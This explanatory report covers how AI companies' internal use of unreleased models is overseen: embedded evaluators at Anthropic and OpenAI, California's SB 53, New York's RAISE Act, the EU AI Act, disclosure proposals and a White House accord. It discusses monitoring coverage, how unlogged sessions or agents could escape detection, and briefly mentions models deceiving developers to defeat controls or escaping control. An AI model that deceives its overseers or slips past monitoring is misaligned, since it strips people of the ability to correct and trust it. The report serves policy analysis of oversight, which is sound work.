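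Companies also worry that assessors will learn trade secrets or find something embarrassing. They can better protect trade secrets by vetting assessors, giving them company laptops and limiting what material they can take away. Charnock and colleagues say that companies will largely have to accept the risk of embarrassment, since an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would give little assurance.

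### Anthropic's arrangement and OpenAI's

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

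A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, each with an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, including during internal deployment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

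| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Limited to the scope agreed with each assessor |
| Length | Ongoing, under a commitment by Dario Amodei | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
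| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

METR's access at Anthropic is broader than what OpenAI gives its assessors, and better suited to finding unexpected gaps. OpenAI involves more organisations, whose different methods may catch different problems, but a narrow scope can stop an assessor from following a surprising lead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-level access. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

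How much a company can redact depends heavily on how its redaction rights are worded. "Confidential" could cover almost anything the company hasn't published. Amodei has proposed letting companies remove security-sensitive, legally privileged and commercially sensitive material, along with other parties' confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Even under that rule, someone has to decide whether an embarrassing coverage figure is also security-sensitive. It often will be, because a precise description of a gap could help someone exploit it. METR dealt with this in its *Frontier Risk Report* by stating that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

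Both arrangements improve on some earlier terms. Before METR (2026) could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A company with that power can keep a bad result from the public.

Independence also costs money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which raises the concern about auditors who sell other services. METR, a nonprofit, avoids that conflict but still depends on Anthropic for access.

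### Could an assessor find use that the company doesn't record?

An assessor could probably find a large or systematic gap in the records. METR's pilot showed that an outsider can discover work that a monitor misses, although some of that work may still have been in a log. The estimate of missing activity at OpenAI is more relevant because it concerns the records themselves. But METR and Redwood were investigating a known incident, so they knew where to look. To find unrecorded use without such a lead, an assessor needs a second source of information, such as computing records, test sessions or conversations with staff.

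Suppose 1,000 employees each use 100 million tokens a day, or 100 billion in total, and the computing records and the logs normally differ by 0.5%. An unlogged agent that uses 20 million tokens a day would be hidden by the company-wide discrepancy of 500 million. It would stand out if the assessor compared the records person by person, because it would add 20% to one employee's normal use. A single unlogged conversation of 50,000 tokens would be too small to detect even then.

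Small and occasional misuse is therefore likely to go unnoticed unless a colleague mentions it or it does visible damage. Misuse that an employee hides is even harder to find, and most assessors aren't looking for it. The minimum programme that Charnock and colleagues recommend and Apollo Research's pilot are both about agents and models. Transluce will review evaluations, so it has little reason to examine staff use. METR's team at Anthropic has the best chance of finding misuse, since it has broad access and should be there long enough to learn how people really work, but it has only six people.

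The second source also has to be independent of the first. If the team that runs the logging system also prepares the computing totals, an assessor may only be comparing the company's account with itself. Assessors therefore need to collect some of the figures directly, but a company could refuse for security reasons that outsiders would struggle to dispute. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If Apollo asked for computing records and didn't get them, it could presumably say so, and readers would know that nobody had independently checked the total.

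## What laws and voluntary commitments require for internal use

Outside assessors see only what a company agrees to show them. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have tried to make companies provide some information about internal use. One test of their laws is a case in which a researcher at a large AI company spends an afternoon questioning an unreleased model, the session leaves no record, and nothing visibly goes wrong. The questions are whether the company has broken the law, whether it must report the session, and whether any regulator will ever hear of it.

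Regulators will most likely not learn that a company's staff used models outside its controls. Neither state law requires a company to log its staff's use of models, and the duty to report incidents mostly applies only when they cause deaths, injuries or enormous damage. The company would break the law mainly by failing to do something it had promised in writing.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which train such models and have annual revenue above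 $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight, and the security of unreleased weights against people inside and outside the company. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" internally.

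Each company decides what its framework promises, and the law makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. If the company has promised to log all use of unreleased models, the researcher's unlogged session violates the framework and carries a penalty of up to $1 million. If it has promised only "appropriate" monitoring, the attorney general, who alone can bring a case, would struggle to show that one missing record broke the promise. Even the maximum penalty is small for companies of this size, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million minimum.

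Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The Act doesn't list what a summary must contain, so a company need not mention how much use its monitors cover. It also can't report a gap it doesn't know about. If a gap went unnoticed for eleven months, the length of the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the company could honestly leave it out of at least three quarterly summaries.

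SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that wrongly believed it logged all internal use could probably rely on that exemption, but it could not if it kept claiming full coverage after finding a gap.

The Act also requires a public report on each new model, but only when the company makes the model available to third parties. A model that only staff use, like Anthropic's Model 2, needs no report. Third parties who get access mainly to develop or evaluate the model don't count, and contractors who rate its answers probably fall into this group.

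#### What counts as an incident

A company has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
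- a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

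A researcher who quietly uses a model outside the company's controls for an afternoon doesn't trigger the duty to report. Even an employee stealing the weights wouldn't trigger it unless someone was hurt or the harm became catastrophic. Deception by a model can be reportable without any injury, but an employee deceiving the company about a session is not. On the published facts, Anthropic's deleted jobs, missing biological filters and break-ins at outside organisations probably wouldn't have been reportable either.

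Legislators added some of these limits by amending the bill, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. They narrowed the definitions of certain kinds of incident to require actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and removed assessments of internal models from public disclosure. The summaries are now confidential. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents, but the Act doesn't require that report to cover the internal-use summaries.

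#### Who can safely report a colleague

If a session leaves no record, a regulator is most likely to learn about it from someone who saw it. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company can't punish them for reporting a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

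Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see these reports every quarter, except those that accuse them personally. That exception is useful if the person avoiding the controls is an executive.

A safety evaluator who sees a colleague break the company's logging promise is therefore well protected, but an ordinary engineer has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The amendments removed the special protection for contractors, although they were the people using the unfiltered models in Anthropic's longest known gap.

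The Act protects people who disclose information but does not expressly protect someone who avoids a control to collect it. A researcher who keeps their work out of the company's records while gathering evidence against managers could be protected in reporting the evidence and still face discipline for how they got it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act copies most of SB 53's wording on internal use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), which Public.Law last checked in October.

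| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes an incident occurred |
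| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Special whistleblower protection | For covered employees | None |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years |

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* treats the researcher's session nearly the same way as California's law. The company breaks the law if it breaks its own framework, and an unlogged session without serious harm isn't an incident. But the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles internal risks, so a vague promise is harder to defend than it is in California.

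New York's Act could also become stricter without new legislation, because it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. That office could presumably ask companies what share of internal use they monitor, which neither statute currently requires them to report.

Under one clause, nothing in the Act stops a large developer from arguing that another person was responsible for the harm, which may help a company whose employee caused it. The argument would be reasonable if the employee had defeated well-designed controls, but much weaker if the company had promised to log the session and hadn't connected the tool.

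### What companies have promised

Both state laws hold companies to their own frameworks, so what each company must do depends heavily on how its framework is worded. Delaney and colleagues cite the versions available in April 2026.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, is the most relevant to staff. It requires safeguards to withstand misaligned models and malicious people inside and outside the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, describes measures for high-stakes internal deployments in which a model might well undermine human control, but these measures are only illustrative, so they are difficult to violate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, treats sabotage by an AI system inside the company as a threat, but its security standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic has promised less about people than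 about models.

None of these clauses commits a company to logging every session. OpenAI's comes closest to covering a malicious employee, but an attorney general would have to prove that the safeguards weren't robust, and one missing record is weak evidence of that. The researcher in the test case also isn't malicious. The Google and Anthropic clauses concern what the model does, so an unrecorded session in which the model behaves well probably wouldn't breach them.

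OpenAI's promise of extra safeguards for "Critical" models doesn't help with an ordinary gap below that level of capability.

### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. A Code of Practice, published that July, gives companies a way to show that they comply. The code binds only the companies that sign it, but others must still comply with the Act. Unlike the two state laws, the Act doesn't explicitly cover a company's own use of its models.

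Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) gives four arguments that it does. The most direct relies on the phrase "putting into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system for "own use". A company that lets staff in Europe use an internal system has arguably put it into service there. Apollo's other arguments are that:

- using a system in the developer's own business may count as placing it on the market
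- a developer based in the EU, or staff who work there, may count as "deployers" when they use it
- the Act may apply when people in the EU use output from a system that runs elsewhere.

The main difficulty is the Act's distinction between a model and a system. For general-purpose models, the relevant article mentions placing them on the market but not putting them into service, so a company could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it never sells. Apollo responds by citing Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the law. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies usually connect internal models to tools and give them permissions, so most would qualify. This argument is convincing for agents, but less so when a researcher runs a checkpoint with nothing attached.

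#### The research exemption

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Apollo looks to EU chemicals law, which associates it with controlled, laboratory-scale work and separates it from product development. On this reading, the exemption covers a model that researchers have made deceptive to study deception, but not an agent that helps build the company's next commercial model. Apollo accepts that the European Commission could read the exemption more broadly, to include some very large research projects.

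A helpful-only version of a commercial model is harder to classify. Its users may be safety researchers who only run experiments, but those experiments help the company decide whether to release a product. Under Apollo's narrow reading of the exemption, the Act would probably still apply to such a model, while a company that wanted the exemption would emphasise the research. If the company won, the exemption would cover some of its models with the fewest safeguards.

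Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company markets a system or puts it into service. Apollo argues that any deployment, including an internal one, ends the exempt period, because otherwise the words "own use" would have little effect. On this reading, a company could not exempt all its internal use by calling it development.

#### Where the readings differ

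Apollo thinks the Act applies to most internal deployment but calls the question open. Kwon and Casper largely follow Apollo's reasoning and add that nobody has tested the Act's boundaries. Delaney and colleagues call the Act's coverage arguable.

They also differ over what regulators would receive. Kwon and Casper think that for a purely internal system, the European AI Office would mostly get a high-level description of the company's processes, because the Code ties detailed model reports to placing a model on the market. Delaney and colleagues treat those reports as a source of information about internal use, since they must describe how the company has used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Apollo's reading of Recital 97 supports Delaney and colleagues, because if building an internal model into a working system places it on the market, the detailed report should be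 due as well.

Even if the Act applies, the researcher's missing log wouldn't clearly breach it. Signatories to the Code must protect against insider threats and describe their security measures, but the provisions these analyses cite don't require a record of every session. The rules on serious incidents cover more than California's, whose definition would usually require somebody to be hurt. Companies must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and Kwon and Casper count a serious cybersecurity breach involving an unreleased model as a serious incident.

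### Why regulators would rarely find out

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that run through these laws: unclear scope, checks that suit a finished product, and regulators' lack of information.

Kwon and Casper's main example of unclear scope is the word "extensively" in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Nobody has defined it, so a company can't be sure whether twenty researchers using a checkpoint for a month would count. This matters less than they suggest, because the word appears only in the clause about reviewing safeguards before deciding to use a model. The duties to manage internal risk and to send summaries apply without it. A better example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025 that they also examine. It treats a model as deployed only when it leaves the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model that doesn't comply would not apply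 to one the developer keeps in its custody.

A company could assess a system in January, then train it further every day, connect it to new tools and change how staff use it. By March the system may be far more capable, even though the company can call each change too small to report. The EU's Code requires an update after a material change, but the company judges what is material. Changes in staff access can also go unreported. If a manager exempts a team from monitoring the day after the company files its summary, the next summary is three months away, and the exemption may have ended by then.

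The lack of information is the most serious of the three for staff use. The federal bill would let officials demand a company's code, training data and model weights, but they would first need to know that the company had a model worth examining. New York's register will list developers for its regulator, but not what they run internally. Both states receive summaries without the underlying data and have no independent way to verify them. A bill in the New York State Legislature would bring in third-party verifiers, hired by the developer, to check whether it follows its own framework.

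Kwon and Casper are concerned with what companies know and regulators don't. An unlogged session adds a difficulty they don't discuss, because the company doesn't know about the session either. Even a regulator that could demand every log would find no record of it. The regulator would need to ask how the company looks for unrecorded use and what it found the last time it looked.

### Two proposals for fuller disclosure

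The laws leave companies a lot of freedom over what to report, and two groups proposed ways to use it in 2026. In April, Delaney and colleagues published a template for reports that would satisfy all three of California, New York and the EU. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions about models' capabilities, use, safeguards and governance.

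Delaney and colleagues focus on internal systems that are riskier than anything the company has released. A system could be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained with a new method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. The company would send regulators an update within 14 days if a change undermined its argument that such a system is safe. An unforeseen security incident could also require an update. Quarterly reports would catch small changes that had added up.

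Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The reports would also cover public models if staff use them for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data. They prefer a separate report to a section in the document that accompanies a new model, since some internal use is unrelated to any release.

The two proposals treat insiders quite differently. Delaney and colleagues devote a whole part of the report to them. It would give regulators:

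- the approximate number of employees and contractors at each level of access, and how many can use versions with reduced safety filters
- how the company monitors access, whether it logs all interactions, and whether it looks for unusual patterns of use
- any case of staff disregarding security rules, whether or not they meant harm.

Under the last item, the company would include the researcher's session in its next report if it found out about the session and the session broke a security rule. None of the laws requires as much. Charnock and colleagues ask who has access, what uses the company prohibits and what policies staff must follow, but their questions are mostly about the models.

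Neither list explicitly includes monitoring coverage, the share of use that a company's monitors see. Delaney and colleagues want to know what the monitors look for, how often they run and their recall, meaning the fraction of known bad behaviour they flag. Charnock and colleagues want a description of the safeguards, such as logging, and of how the company has tested them. A company could answer all of this accurately without disclosing the share of use that its monitors never see. Adding that share, with an estimate of unrecorded use and an explanation of how the company made the estimate, would be a small change to either proposal.

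Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish could also discourage a company from examining its own practices, because it might have to disclose bad results. A regulator could reduce this effect by treating a gap that a company finds and closes as a sign of competence, and penalizing only the gaps it hides.

### Would disclosure help attackers?

Companies can reasonably object that describing their monitoring also shows people how to avoid it. Delaney and colleagues therefore put everything about insiders in a confidential annex for regulators. They point out that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system. They also want companies to consider whether a misbehaving model might read what they publish.

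Charnock and colleagues argue that whether information should be public depends on its type. How a company trains a model to behave well can be public because it usually reveals no particular weakness. The details of a classifier or monitor may reveal one, so they should go to regulators or trusted reviewers instead. Sharing these details can also improve security. Government testers with access to nonpublic versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers found weaknesses, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the classifiers.

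Coverage figures are mostly among the safer details to publish. If a company announces that its monitoring covers 94% of agent use, an outsider learns almost nothing about where the other 6% is, and an employee with an exemption already knows about it. A list of tools not connected to monitoring would be dangerous to publish only until they were connected. Anthropic described the missing filters on its contractor platforms in detail after restoring them, so other companies could learn from the account without being able to exploit it.

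The objection is stronger against the confidential reports than the public ones. A state office that holds every large developer's list of weaknesses is an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. SB 53 tells the Office of Emergency Services to restrict the internal-use reports to staff who need them and to protect them from unauthorised access, but how well it does so will depend on its security budget and expertise. This risk is a good reason to keep the most detailed records at the company and let inspectors read them there, though it does little to justify withholding a percentage.

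### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) describes four layers of oversight and says the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

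In December, the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set January dates for reviews by their boards.

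The standards for internal controls could matter more for the researcher's session than the state laws. If they require companies to log all use of unreleased models and look for unlogged use, an auditor will have something definite to check. If they require only "appropriate" controls, the auditor will be in the same position as California's attorney general. The accord also covers Meta and Google, which aren't known to have published figures on how much internal use they monitor. But it is voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. The companies will also choose and pay their auditors, unless the standards provide otherwise.

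Congress could still replace the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws, while imposing a duty of care on companies and letting the government block unsafe models. Neither draft is known to have become law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal act that regulated only the release of models could remove the quarterly summaries on internal use without replacing them.
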